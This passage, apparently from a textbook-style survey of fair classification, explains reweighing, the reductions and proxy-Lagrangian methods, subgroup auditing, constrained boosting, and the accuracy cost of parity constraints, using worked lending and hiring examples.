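Kamiran and Calders expected a classifier trained on balanced data to discriminate less, and in their tests it usually did, but balancing the data doesn't guarantee this. At the bank whose records show repayment, group A's repayment rate is 80% in postcode 1 and 60% in postcode 2, while group B's is 30% and 10%. Four fifths of A live in postcode 1 and four fifths of B in postcode 2. After reweighing, the weighted repayment rate is 45% in both groups. Within each group, people in postcode 1 still repay more often, so a classifier that sees only the postcode gives scores of 0.56 for postcode 1 and 0.34 for postcode 2. With a threshold of 0.5, it approves everyone in postcode 1 and nobody in postcode 2. That means it approves 80% of A and 20% of B, the same 60-point gap as before reweighing.

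### Parity as a set of linear constraints

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) reduce the constrained problem to a series of ordinary weighted classification problems. They set the weights based on the classifier's decisions.

The first step is to write parity as inequalities. For demographic parity, each group's acceptance rate must be within c of the overall rate. Two groups need four inequalities, an upper and a lower limit for each. Equalized odds needs eight, because the limits apply separately to people with positive and negative labels.

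These inequalities are linear in the decisions because a group's acceptance rate is the number of members the classifier accepts divided by the size of the group, which is fixed. Precision is not linear because its denominator, the number of people accepted, changes with the classifier. The method therefore cannot enforce equal precision or calibration.

With only two groups, one can limit the parity gap itself. The task is then to minimise the error rate subject to −c ≤ gap ≤ c, and the Lagrangian combines the goal and the limits in one expression:

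L = error + λ₊ × (gap − c) + λ₋ × (−gap − c).

The multipliers λ₊ and λ₋ cannot be negative. Suppose an opponent chooses them to make L as large as possible. If the classifier exceeds a limit, the opponent can increase L without bound by raising the corresponding multiplier. If the classifier respects both limits, L is largest when both multipliers are zero, and it then equals the error rate. The classifier with the lowest L against this opponent is therefore the most accurate one within the limits.

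Agarwal and colleagues find it by simulating this game. In each round, one algorithm updates the multipliers to raise L, then an ordinary learning algorithm trains a new classifier to lower L.

### One round of the game

Suppose the bank wants a gap of at most 30 points. The method keeps a running total for each limit, θ₊ and θ₋, starting at zero. After each round it adds the amount by which the classifier exceeded the limit, or subtracts the amount by which it fell short, multiplied by a step size (here 1). The totals determine the multipliers through

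λ₊ = B × exp(θ₊) / (1 + exp(θ₊) + exp(θ₋)),

and likewise for λ₋. B is a cap on the sum of the multipliers, also 1 here.

In the first round the two multipliers are equal and cancel out, so training proceeds as usual. The classifier approves postcode 1 and refuses postcode 2, with an error rate of 25% and a gap of 60 percentage points (0.6). The gap is 0.3 above the upper limit and 0.9 above the lower one, so θ₊ becomes 0.3 and θ₋ becomes −0.9. The multipliers are now 0.49 and 0.15, a difference of 0.34.

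The second round turns this difference into weights. Each wrong decision adds 1/n to the error rate, where n is the number of people. Approving a member of A adds 2/n to the gap, because A contains n/2 people. This approval therefore carries an extra penalty equal to 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 errors, while approving a member of B reduces the penalty by the same amount. Each person's weight is the difference between the total penalties for approving and refusing them.

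| Applicant | Share of postcode 1 | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repays | 64% | 0.68 | 1 | 0.32 |
| A, defaults | 16% | 1.68 | 0 | 1.68 |
| B, repays | 6% | −0.68 | 1 | 1.68 |
| B, defaults | 14% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

In postcode 1, approval is wrong for people who default, whose weighted share is 0.16 × 1.68 + 0.14 × 0.32 = 0.314, and refusal is wrong for people who repay, whose weighted share is 0.64 × 0.32 + 0.06 × 1.68 = 0.306. Refusal now has a slightly lower weighted error there and remains better in postcode 2, so the second classifier refuses everyone. Its gap is zero, which is below the limit, so the multipliers fall again for the third round.

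If the difference between the multipliers exceeded 0.5, approving a member of A who repays would carry a larger penalty than refusing them. The method would then relabel these members of A as refusals for training, and members of B who default as approvals.

The learning algorithm receives only features, labels and weights, so it can be almost any standard program. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, reports that the version in the open-source Python library Fairlearn requires only that the learner can fit a model and make predictions. The method needs the protected attribute to calculate the weights, but the trained classifier doesn't have to take it as an input.

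### Why the answer is a mixture

If the bank's game continues, it never settles on one classifier. When the difference between the multipliers is below 1/3, the best response is to approve postcode 1, which makes the multipliers rise. When the difference is a little above 1/3, the best response is to refuse everyone, which makes them fall. After about ten rounds, the two classifiers alternate.

The method therefore returns all the classifiers it has trained and picks one at random for each decision. In the long run, the bank uses each of its two classifiers half the time. Its expected gap is the average of 60 and 0 points, which is exactly the 30-point limit, and its expected error rate is the average of 25% and 45%, or 35%. The only single classifiers within the limit approve everyone or refuse everyone, and the better of these is wrong 45% of the time.

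Randomising helps because a mixture's expected error rate and gap are averages of its classifiers' error rates and gaps, weighted by how often each classifier is used. In the earlier example of three classifiers, no penalty weight could select the second. But using the first 40% of the time and the third 60% gives the same 8-point gap as the second, with an error rate of 21.6% instead of 22%.

The drawback is that identical applicants may get different answers. Everyone in postcode 1 has a 50% chance of a loan, so someone refused on Monday might be approved on Tuesday. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, note that this is often unacceptable in real applications. The bank could let the classifiers vote instead, but the resulting decisions may violate the limit. If it weighted its first classifier slightly more than its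 second, the first would decide every application and the gap would return to 60 points.

Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that returns a single classifier. It trains one classifier for each point on a grid of multipliers, and the developer chooses among them. Reweighing corresponds to one point on the grid for equalized odds. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it has three and six dimensions respectively, which they think would take too much computation to search. The grid search sometimes failed to find the classifiers with the smallest gaps on the training data, but its results on new data were very close to those of the mixture.

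### What the guarantee covers

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the game comes close to equilibrium. Let ν be the most that either side could still gain by changing its choice. On the training data, the mixture's error rate is then at most 2ν above that of the best mixture within the limits, and it exceeds each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. The number of rounds needed is at most

4ρ²B² ln(K + 1)/ν²,

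where K is the number of inequalities and ρ is the largest amount by which any classifier could break or clear a limit.

The constraint is therefore only approximately hard. With B = 10 and ν = 0.05, the proof allows the bank's gap to exceed its limit by up to 11 points and the game to last up to about 142,000 rounds. Cutting the possible excess to about 1 point requires B = 100, which multiplies the maximum number of rounds by 100. These are worst-case figures, and the method stops as soon as it measures a small enough ν. The number of constraints has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm.

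Sampling error also weakens the parity guarantee for people outside the training data. For most common kinds of classifier, this error shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples in each group, so the guarantee is weakest for the smallest groups.

The proof also assumes that the learning algorithm finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error in every round, which is computationally hard in the worst case, even for linear classifiers. In practice, developers use logistic regression or boosted trees, which minimise a smooth surrogate for that error. A surrogate does less harm inside the learner because the multipliers still depend on actual decisions and keep rising as long as the real gap is too large. A poor learner may still close the gap only by making many more errors, or may fail to close it.

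Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on census income data, the COMPAS data, the Dutch census and records of American law graduates, which were used to predict who would pass the bar exam. They trained logistic regression and boosted trees with limits between 0.1 and 10 points, and measured the results on a held-out quarter of the data. Almost every method reduced the gap substantially with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where errors rose most in relative terms. Within statistical uncertainty, the reductions method did at least as well as reweighing, relabelling and post-processing. Reweighing was accurate for the gap it achieved, but that gap was often still large, and the method has no setting to reduce it further.

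### True rates for the multipliers, surrogates for the gradients

Retraining a large neural network from scratch in every round would take a lot of computation. Cotter and colleagues instead update the classifier and the multipliers together, in small steps, during a single training run. The classifier's step requires a gradient, which brings back the problem of flat acceptance rates. The multipliers' step avoids this problem because L weights each violation by its multiplier, so the slope of L with respect to a multiplier is the size of that violation, which the algorithm can measure by counting decisions.

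They therefore use different quantities for the two updates:

- the classifier lowers λ₀ × loss + Σ λᵢ × surrogate violationᵢ
- the multipliers raise Σ λᵢ × true violationᵢ

All the multipliers, including λ₀, add up to 1. While the classifier violates a constraint, weight moves from the loss to that constraint. Once the classifier satisfies every constraint with room to spare, the weight moves back to the loss. Cotter and colleagues call this pair of objectives the proxy-Lagrangian. "Proxy" here means a surrogate that appears in only one of the two objectives, not a proxy for a protected attribute. As in SearchFair, the surrogate only has to move the classifier in the right direction, while the true rates determine how much weight the constraint gets.

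They tried this on census income with a linear classifier and four constraints. The true positive rates of women, men, black people and white people each had to be at least 95% of the overall true positive rate. They used the hinge function as a surrogate, which replaces the step from 0 to 1 with max(0, 1 + t), where t is the signed distance from the boundary. The hinge is never below the step but can be far above it. At t = 3, for example, one acceptance counts as four. The table shows each group's true positive rate as a percentage of the overall rate, measured on new data.

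| Training method | Errors | Women | Men | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Surrogates for both updates | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| True rates for the multipliers | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

With surrogates for both updates, the classifier satisfied the constraints by a wide margin, but it reversed the original gaps and made more errors. With true rates for the multiplier update, it made no more errors than the unconstrained classifier. It met the 95% limit on the training data but narrowly missed it for women and black people on new data. A constraint met exactly leaves no margin for sampling error, so a developer who needs to meet a limit on new data should train with a slightly stricter one.

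The theoretical guarantees are weaker than these results might suggest. The two sides optimise different quantities, and finding an ordinary equilibrium of such a game is computationally intractable. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker kind of equilibrium is enough to nearly satisfy the true constraints. But their bound on the loss is relative only to classifiers that satisfy the stricter surrogate constraints, so it does not explain the low error rate. The bound also requires either a convex loss and convex surrogates or a learner that can solve non-convex problems almost perfectly, so they offer no guarantee for neural networks trained in the usual way.

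The result is again a mixture, here of 100 snapshots saved during training. Cotter and colleagues shrink it by solving a linear programme for the snapshot probabilities that minimise the loss within the limits. With m constraints, the solution needs at most m + 1 snapshots. The bank, whose single active constraint was the upper limit on the gap, needed two classifiers. The census mixture shrank from 100 models to three.

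### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

All these methods equalise rates across groups the developer has listed. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can go wrong with a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. Suppose each of the four combinations of race and sex makes up a quarter of the population.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
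|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity by race and by sex yet refuse every black woman and every white man. Treating the four combinations of race and sex as separate groups would solve this problem, but 18 yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations. A constraint also can't require parity for every possible set of people, because the people a classifier wrongly refuses form a set with an acceptance rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups defined by a simple rule on the protected attributes, such as "black and female" or a weighted sum above some cut-off.

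They require every such subgroup to satisfy

(share of the population) × |subgroup's acceptance rate − overall rate| ≤ γ.

For the black women in the table, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Multiplying by the subgroup's share keeps chance differences among a few people from affecting the test, but it also gives small subgroups little protection. With γ = 0.01, the acceptance rate can differ from the overall rate by 5 points for a subgroup that makes up 20% of the population, and by 50 points for one that makes up 2%.

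Kearns and colleagues search for the subgroup with the largest violation, without checking every subgroup, by training a second model to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the classifier accepts half of all people and some subgroup has a violation of γ, a rule based on that subgroup predicts the decisions with an accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ. In the example, predicting that the classifier refuses black women and accepts everyone else is right 75% of the time. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies a subgroup whose acceptance rate is unusual. The same search works for false positive rates when restricted to people with negative labels.

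Because of this equivalence, the search is as hard as learning to predict from noisy data. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find the worst subgroup, even when simple combinations of attributes define the subgroups. Ordinary learning methods often succeed anyway, but if they find nothing, a badly treated subgroup may still exist.

Kearns and colleagues include the search in a game like that of Agarwal and colleagues. In each round, an "Auditor" finds the subgroup with the largest violation and places the whole penalty on it, instead of keeping a multiplier for each constraint. A "Learner" then retrains the classifier. One version adds random noise to the Learner's losses and provably comes close to the best fair mixture in a polynomial number of rounds, if both players solve their learning problems optimally. In a simpler and faster version, each player responds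 to the average of the other's past choices, but convergence is guaranteed only in the limit.

They tested the simpler version on the Communities and Crime data with 18 protected attributes. Standard methods violated parity for subgroups, while the game produced classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across all subgroups defined by a weighted sum of the attributes. Such violations appear to be common. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up that tested methods including reweighing, adversarial training and post-processing. These methods often satisfied parity for each attribute alone, but not for combinations of attributes.

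### More than two classes

Two papers from 2026 extend the reductions method to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as the Austrian model that sorts job seekers into three risk groups. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) requires every group to have the same chance of each outcome, so nobody has to decide which outcome is desirable. With two groups and three outcomes, demographic parity then takes 12 inequalities and equalized odds takes 36. The game can handle this many because the number of rounds grows slowly with the number of constraints.

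Their method can also enforce several fairness measures at once. They compared it with six others on seven data sets with more than two outcomes and three with two, and report that it improved fairness by 92% in the best case. The impossibility results still limit which measures can be satisfied together, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees become empty if the constraints contradict each other.

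Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, work out what the best possible unaware classifier looks like. For demographic parity, it gives a person with features x the outcome i with the highest value of

P(Y = i | x) + Σ λᵢₐ × (1 − P(G = a | x) / P(G = a)),

where the sum runs over the groups a, and λᵢₐ is a multiplier that may be negative. The ratio compares the chance that this person belongs to group a with the group's share of the population.

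In the bank's second round, the multiplier for approving members of A is 0.68. A makes up four fifths of postcode 1 and half of the population, so the ratio is 1.6. The value of approving people in postcode 1 is 0.70 − 0.68 × 0.6 = 0.29, just below the 0.30 for refusing them. The weights produced the same decision. The formula also shows that the most accurate unaware classifier under demographic parity generally has to use permitted features as proxies, because its decision depends on an estimate of a person's group, which it does not receive.

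The best classifier needs to randomise only when two outcomes tie. Zhang, Li and colleagues simplify the problem by adding a term that rewards randomness. This term turns every choice into a set of probabilities that vary smoothly with the multipliers, but it also makes more decisions partly random. They derive one algorithm that applies the formula for these probabilities during training, by solving a series of weighted problems, and another that applies it after training. Both algorithms approach the best trade-off between accuracy and parity as the data grows, and they report that both did better than existing methods on several data sets.

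### Constrained boosting

*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) returns to constraints on the training weights. Its method, FairProj, builds on AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm that trains a series of very simple classifiers and combines their votes. Before each round, AdaBoost gives more weight to people the current vote misclassifies. FairProj then changes these weights as little as possible so that the total weight on people with positive labels differs between the groups by at most ε. The next simple classifier trains on the adjusted weights, but how much its vote counts depends on its error under the unadjusted weights.

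Keeping the original weights for the votes preserves AdaBoost's proof that the loss shrinks exponentially. A classifier with a weighted error rate of 1/2 − γ has an "edge" of γ. In ordinary AdaBoost, each round multiplies the loss by at most exp(−2γ²). In FairProj, this bound becomes exp(−2(γ − δ)²), where δ, which Asiaee and Aryan call the cost of fairness, grows with the distance between the original and adjusted weights.

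The bound applies only if the edge γ is larger than δ. The paper's own experiment on census income, with ε = 0.25, did not meet this condition, since the average edge was 0.133 and the average δ was 0.326. The edge under the original weights was 0.131, so by this measure the adjustment did almost no harm, and δ greatly overstates the harm.

Like reweighing, FairProj does not guarantee a fair classifier, as Asiaee and Aryan state. They compared it with other methods using simple classifiers that each apply a single yes-or-no test. Each cell shows the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, followed by accuracy, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

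| Method | Census income (sex) | German credit (sex) | COMPAS data (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.5; 85.4% | 9.7; 74.5% | 18.8; 66.9% |
| Reweighing | 11.5; 85.3% | 5.7; 74.9% | 17.9; 66.2% |
| FairProj, ε = 0.25 | 4.3; 81.1% | 4.6; 73.3% | 18.8; 66.9% |
| FairProj, ε = 0.10 | 2.9; 80.4% | 6.3; 73.5% | 16.9; 66.0% |
| Reductions, limit of 5 points | 0.0; 76.1% | 0.0; 70.0% | 5.0; 58.6% |

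On the census income data, FairProj closed most of the gap. However, it stopped after 10 rounds with the looser limit and about 5 with the stricter one, while AdaBoost ran for 100, so some of the improvement may come from using a much simpler model. The German results are too noisy to rank the methods.

The reductions method probably achieved perfect parity on the first two data sets by giving everyone the same label, since neither its gap nor its accuracy varied across the ten splits. Giving everyone the more common label is correct about 76% of the time on the census data and 70% on the German data.

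On the COMPAS data, constraining the weights achieved little. With ε = 0.25, the weights already met the limit, so FairProj was identical to AdaBoost. The reductions method, which constrains decisions, cut the gap from 19 points to 5, but accuracy fell by 8 points.

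## How much accuracy must parity cost?

A constrained classifier loses some accuracy because of its training method, which may use a poor surrogate or have too little data. The rest of the loss is unavoidable with any algorithm. To find the unavoidable part, researchers imagine a bank that knows each applicant's true chance of repaying, given everything it can observe about them, and work out the bank's most accurate decisions under a parity constraint.

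### A threshold for each group

Suppose groups A and B are equal in size. Chances of repaying are spread evenly between 20% and 100% in A and between 0% and 60% in B, so the base rates are 60% and 30%. If approving someone who won't repay is as bad as rejecting someone who would, the most accurate rule approves everyone whose chance is above 50%. This rule is still wrong 28.5% of the time, because even a perfect estimate of someone's chance leaves the outcome uncertain.

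Now suppose the bank must satisfy demographic parity. Within each group it should still approve the applicants most likely to repay, so it only has to decide how many. Approving one more person from each group keeps the acceptance rates equal. If their chances of repaying are a and b, approving both instead of refusing them changes the expected number of correct decisions by (2a − 1) + (2b − 1). This is positive when a + b is greater than 1, so the bank should stop when the two thresholds add up to 1. In this example they are 0.66 in A and 0.34 in B.

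Equal opportunity also requires two thresholds, but slightly different ones.

| Constraint | Threshold in A, B | Acceptance rate in A, B | True positive rate in A, B | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50 | 62%, 17% | 78%, 31% | 28.5% |
| Demographic parity | 0.66, 0.34 | 43%, 43% | 59%, 67% | 32.1% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.62, 0.36 | 47%, 40% | 64%, 64% | 31.1% |

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that this pattern is general. They considered a court that detains defendants before trial and weighs the violent crimes it prevents against the number of people it detains. Without a parity constraint, the court does best by detaining everyone above a single risk threshold. If it must satisfy demographic parity or equalise false positive rates, it does best by using a separate threshold for each group.

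Their proof for false positive rates works by swapping defendants. Suppose a rule detains 100 people with a 20% risk of reoffending and releases 160 people from the same group with a 50% risk. Each set contains 80 people who would not reoffend, so detaining the second set instead of the first leaves the false positive rate unchanged. But the number of detained people who would have reoffended rises from 20 to 80. Swaps like this improve any rule that detains lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk people in the same group, until the rule detains only the people in that group above a risk threshold.

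The proof assumes that risk varies smoothly, so that no large set of people shares the same score. The bank in the postcode example had to randomise because everyone in postcode 1 had the same score. Equalized odds often requires randomising too, because using one threshold per group seldom equalises both error rates across groups. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, therefore allow a random choice between several thresholds within a group. They also warn that estimating the best thresholds from a small sample can be very sensitive to noise.

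Accuracy and parity can conflict even when groups have equal base rates. Suppose a court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. Everyone in one group has a risk of 20%. In a second group, half the people have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 35%. The average risk is 20% in both groups, but the court detains nobody in the first and half of the second. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with two smooth risk distributions that have the same average.

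### Why the first steps are cheap

Demographic parity changes the decision for 23% of applicants in the example but raises the error rate by only 3.6 percentage points, because the bank reverses the decisions it was least sure about.

The error rate also rises slowly at first as the gap in acceptance rates narrows. Halving the gap, from 46 points to 23, adds 0.9 points to the error rate, and closing the rest adds another 2.7. Kamiran and Calders expected such a curve for classifiers that produce scores, and found one in census income data. A bank that had only yes-or-no decisions would have to choose at random which ones to reverse. In the example, reaching parity that way would add 11.5 points to the error rate, and the increase would be proportional to the gap removed.

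Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, analysed the best accuracy possible at any level of parity. If the two groups are of equal size and the gap in their acceptance rates is limited, the best thresholds are ½ + λ for the favoured group and ½ − λ for the other, where λ depends on the limit. If the groups differ in size, the smaller group's threshold moves further. They also proved that the curve of accuracy loss against the gap is convex, so each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size. The ordinary classifier remains the best choice if its gap is already within the limit, as *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) states formally.

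The steepness of the curve depends on the population. Menon and Williamson attribute the loss of accuracy to how closely a person's chance of a positive label is aligned with their chance of belonging to a particular group. Parity greatly reduces accuracy when people who almost certainly repay are also almost certainly in A, because the bank then has few borderline cases to reverse. If the features reveal little about group membership, the ordinary classifier has only a small gap to start with.

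### When the classifier does not receive the group

As the formula by Zhang, Li and colleagues showed, the best unaware classifier under demographic parity depends on an estimate of each person's group. Let q(x) be the chance that someone with features x is in A. With groups of equal size, Menon and Williamson's result for demographic parity becomes: approve if

P(Y = 1 | x) > ½ + λ × (2q(x) − 1).

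With λ = 0.2, an applicant whose features suggest an 80% chance of being in A needs a 62% chance of repaying. Someone equally likely to be in either group needs 50%, and someone with a 20% chance of being in A needs 38%. If the classifier receives the applicant's group as an input, q(x) is either 1 or 0, and the formula gives the two fixed thresholds from before.

Under the sliding threshold, two members of A with the same chance of repaying can get different decisions because one of them lives, studies or works in a way that is more common in B. The threshold can also reduce accuracy, since an ideal aware classifier is at least as accurate at any given gap.

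For equal opportunity, the classifier instead needs the probability that someone is in A if their label is positive. The correction multiplies the person's probability of a positive label rather than adding to the threshold.

Following these formulas, Menon and Williamson train one logistic regression to predict the label and another to predict the group, then combine the two. Changing λ adjusts the trade-off between accuracy and fairness without retraining either model. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues use labelled data to estimate the chance of a positive label and unlabelled data to set the thresholds for equal opportunity, which helps when labels are scarce. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) covers aware and unaware classifiers, demographic parity and equalized odds in a single framework.

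*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proves that training can also produce the same classifier if it sets a separate penalty for each kind of mistake on each person, much as the reductions method does with its weights. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) adds that separate thresholds for each group can be optimal even for a model that isn't given people's group membership, provided that its features reveal it.

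### The least error that demographic parity allows

Better information reduces errors, but under demographic parity it cannot eliminate them unless the base rates are equal. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |base rate in A − base rate in B|

for every classifier that satisfies demographic parity, whatever its features and training method.

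A classifier that accepts a share r of a group whose base rate is p must misclassify at least |p − r| of the group. For example, if 60% are qualified and it accepts 45%, it wrongly rejects at least 15% of the group. Under demographic parity r is the same in both groups, so with base rates of 60% and 30% the two error rates add up to at least |0.6 − r| + |0.3 − r|, which is at least 0.3 for any r.

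With groups of equal size, the average error is therefore at least 15%, even if the bank knows exactly who will repay. Any acceptance rate between 30% and 60% achieves this minimum, but the rate determines which group the errors fall on. At 60%, the bank wrongly approves 30% of B. At 30%, it refuses half the people in A who would repay. At 45%, each group has an error rate of 15%, and no acceptance rate can bring both groups below that.

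If the bank tolerates a gap, the minimum sum falls by the size of that gap. A gap of 10 points lowers the minimum sum from 30% to 20%, and the minimum average from 15% to 10%.

The bound adds the two error rates without regard to the sizes of the groups, so it is a poor guide to overall accuracy when one group is small. If B makes up only 10% of applicants, the bank can leave A's decisions alone and accept 60% of B, which produces errors in only 3% of all decisions. Kamiran and Calders had already found that, in general, a perfect classifier's accuracy falls by the gap removed multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population. If the bank also has to keep the total number of loans fixed, the gap is instead multiplied by twice the product of the two groups' shares. The loss then rises to 5.4% when B is a tenth of applicants, but is 15% with or without this requirement when the groups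 are equal in size.

The bound sets a minimum for total error, not for the extra error due to parity. On census income data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes, so under parity the error rates for men and women had to add up to at least 19.7%. The error rates of Zhao and Gordon's ordinary neural network added up to 27.5%, so the bound did not rule out reaching parity without adding error. Adversarial training cut the gap in acceptance rates from 18.9 points to 3.2, and the sum of the error rates rose only to 29.5%.

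Equalized odds and equal opportunity have no such minimum, because a perfect classifier satisfies both. Better information therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of constraint. Replacing the uncertain chances in the earlier table with perfect information would raise the errors added by demographic parity from 3.6 points to 15 and reduce those added by equal opportunity from 2.6 points to zero.

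### When correcting a finished model falls short

Hardt and colleagues showed that correcting a finished model's thresholds, without changing its training, is optimal for equalized odds if the model gives the exact chance of a positive label. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) showed that this correction can perform badly when the model doesn't meet that condition.

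In a version of their example, half of all people have a positive label. Group membership matches the label 95% of the time, and one other feature, a test result, matches it 90% of the time. Among people with the same label, the test result doesn't depend on the group. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier ignores the test and accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other, because group membership is right more often when it and the test disagree.

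An engineer who has only these decisions and each person's group cannot tell members of the same group apart. To satisfy equalized odds, the corrected classifier has to accept everyone with the same probability, which makes it wrong half the time. A classifier trained under the constraint could follow the test instead, which would satisfy equalized odds exactly and be wrong 10% of the time.

Scores that estimate each person's chance of a positive label would have solved the problem. In the favoured group, that chance is 99% for people who pass the test and 68% for people who fail. In the other group, it is 32% for people who pass and 1% for people who fail. A threshold of 0.8 in the favoured group and 0.2 in the other therefore accepts exactly the people who passed. Training with a strictly convex loss, such as squared error, produces these scores if the model is flexible enough and has unlimited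 data.

Real models have limited data and often limited flexibility. Woodworth and colleagues also consider a linear model that can use only one feature. Even when trained with squared error, this model uses the group instead of the test, and no later correction can recover the information in the test. These examples show that correction can fail completely. They don't show that it usually does, because they are extreme: few real data sets have a protected attribute that predicts the label better than anything else.

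Woodworth and colleagues recommend training a classifier on half of the data under an approximate equalized-odds constraint, then using the other half to correct any remaining gap in error rates between groups. The correction sets only four probabilities: in each group, the chance of final acceptance for people the classifier accepted and for people it refused. Removing a remaining gap of 5 percentage points this way raises the overall error rate by at most 5 percentage points.

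The second step helps because a flexible classifier can satisfy the constraint on its training data by chance and violate it on new data. With training alone, the possible violation grows with the model's complexity. After the correction, it depends only on the number of people in the rarest combination of group and label.

### Why exact training is hard

No amount of data guarantees exact parity. In a small sample, it may not even be possible to match the rates. For example, if one group has two qualified people and the other has three, a classifier without randomisation can have a true positive rate of 0, ½ or 1 in the first group and 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 in the second. The rates match only if it accepts all the qualified people or none.

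Equalized odds can also make training computationally hard. Minimising a convex loss is easy for a linear classifier, but Woodworth and colleagues proved that getting close to the loss of the best linear classifier that satisfies equalized odds takes exponential time in the worst case. This is true even if the constraint applies only to the yes-or-no decisions and may be violated by up to 12.5 percentage points.

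Their proof starts with a prediction task that has no groups and that no efficient algorithm is believed to solve. It treats the people in this task as one group and adds a second group with only two kinds of people, chosen so that satisfying equalized odds requires accurate predictions in the first group as well. An efficient way to train the constrained classifier would therefore also solve the original task. The result assumes that refuting random K-XOR formulas, a standard hard problem in logic, takes exponential time.

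This does not contradict the guarantees of the reductions method, which assume a learner that can find the lowest weighted error in every round. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so ordinary data may be much easier.

Woodworth and colleagues propose a weaker condition that is easy to enforce:

Cov(S, G) × Var(Y) = Cov(S, Y) × Cov(Y, G),

where S is the score, G the group and Y the label. It allows the score to be related to the group only as far as the relation of each to the label explains. For linear models this is a single linear constraint, so the problem stays convex. With squared error, one can even train the model first and correct its scores afterwards without losing anything. But like Zafar and colleagues' covariance, the condition concerns averages of scores, so in general it does not guarantee equal error rates in the decisions.

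### When the labels are wrong

All these losses in accuracy are measured against the labels. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) argue in *Unlocking Fairness* that much of the research is inconsistent, because people who design fair classifiers often cite biased labels as the reason for their work, then judge the results by accuracy on the same labels. When Wick and colleagues controlled the amount of bias in their data and accounted for it in the evaluation, the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared under assumptions they consider reasonable.

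Suppose groups A and B are equal in size, and 60% of each is qualified. The training labels are correct for A. In B, managers turned down two thirds of the qualified people at random, so only 20% of the group has a positive label. A classifier that uses each person's qualifications and group to minimise errors against these labels rejects every qualified person in B, because only a third of them have a positive label.

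The table shows the most accurate decisions, judged by the records, under each constraint. The constraints also use the recorded labels.

| Constraint | Decisions | Errors against the records | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept the qualified in A, refuse all of B | 10% | 30% |
| Equal opportunity | Accept everyone qualified | 20% | 0% |
| Demographic parity | Accept everyone qualified | 20% | 0% |
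| Equalized odds | Accept everyone qualified and half of the unqualified in A | 30% | 10% |

Equal opportunity works because the people in B who kept their positive labels are a random sample of its qualified members, so the true positive rate among them is the same as among all qualified people in B. The learner must therefore accept the same share of qualified people in both groups. Raising that share by 10 points removes mistakes on 6% of A and adds apparent mistakes on only 2% of B, so the learner does best by accepting every qualified person. The constraint lowers accuracy on the recorded labels by 10 points but raises true accuracy from 70% to 100%.

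Equalized odds fails because half of B's negative labels belong to qualified people. Accepting every qualified person therefore appears to give B a false positive rate of 50%, compared with zero in A. The learner equalizes the rates by accepting unqualified people in A.

Blum and Stangl (2020) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that training under equal opportunity can recover the most accurate classifier under several models of bias, including those in which positive examples from the disadvantaged group are randomly mislabelled as negative or missing from the data.

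The recovery depends on several conditions, and the example is easy to break:

- **The flips must be random among qualified people.** Suppose managers accepted the third of B's qualified members who had never taken a career break and refused the rest. A learner that sees career breaks can copy this exactly. Its recorded true positive rate is 100% in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity, yet it wrongly refuses 40% of B.
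- **The other group's labels must be sound.** If managers also marked a quarter of the unqualified people in A as qualified, accepting exactly the qualified people would appear to give a true positive rate of 86% in A and 100% in B. Equal opportunity would then rule out the correct decisions.
- **The disadvantaged group must not dominate the data.** If B made up more than three quarters of the applicants, the apparent mistakes in B would outweigh the real ones in A. The best way to satisfy equal opportunity would be to refuse everyone.
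- **The most accurate classifier must itself satisfy the constraint.** In the lending example at the start of this section, the most accurate rule had true positive rates of 78% and 31%. Equal opportunity excludes that rule however good or bad the labels are. Demographic parity recovers the right decisions in the hiring example only because 60% of both groups are qualified.

Sometimes a constraint is unnecessary because removing the group is enough. In the hiring example, two thirds of all qualified people have positive labels, so a learner that did not receive the group would accept every qualified person. But if another feature revealed the group, the learner could use it as a proxy and reject group B again.

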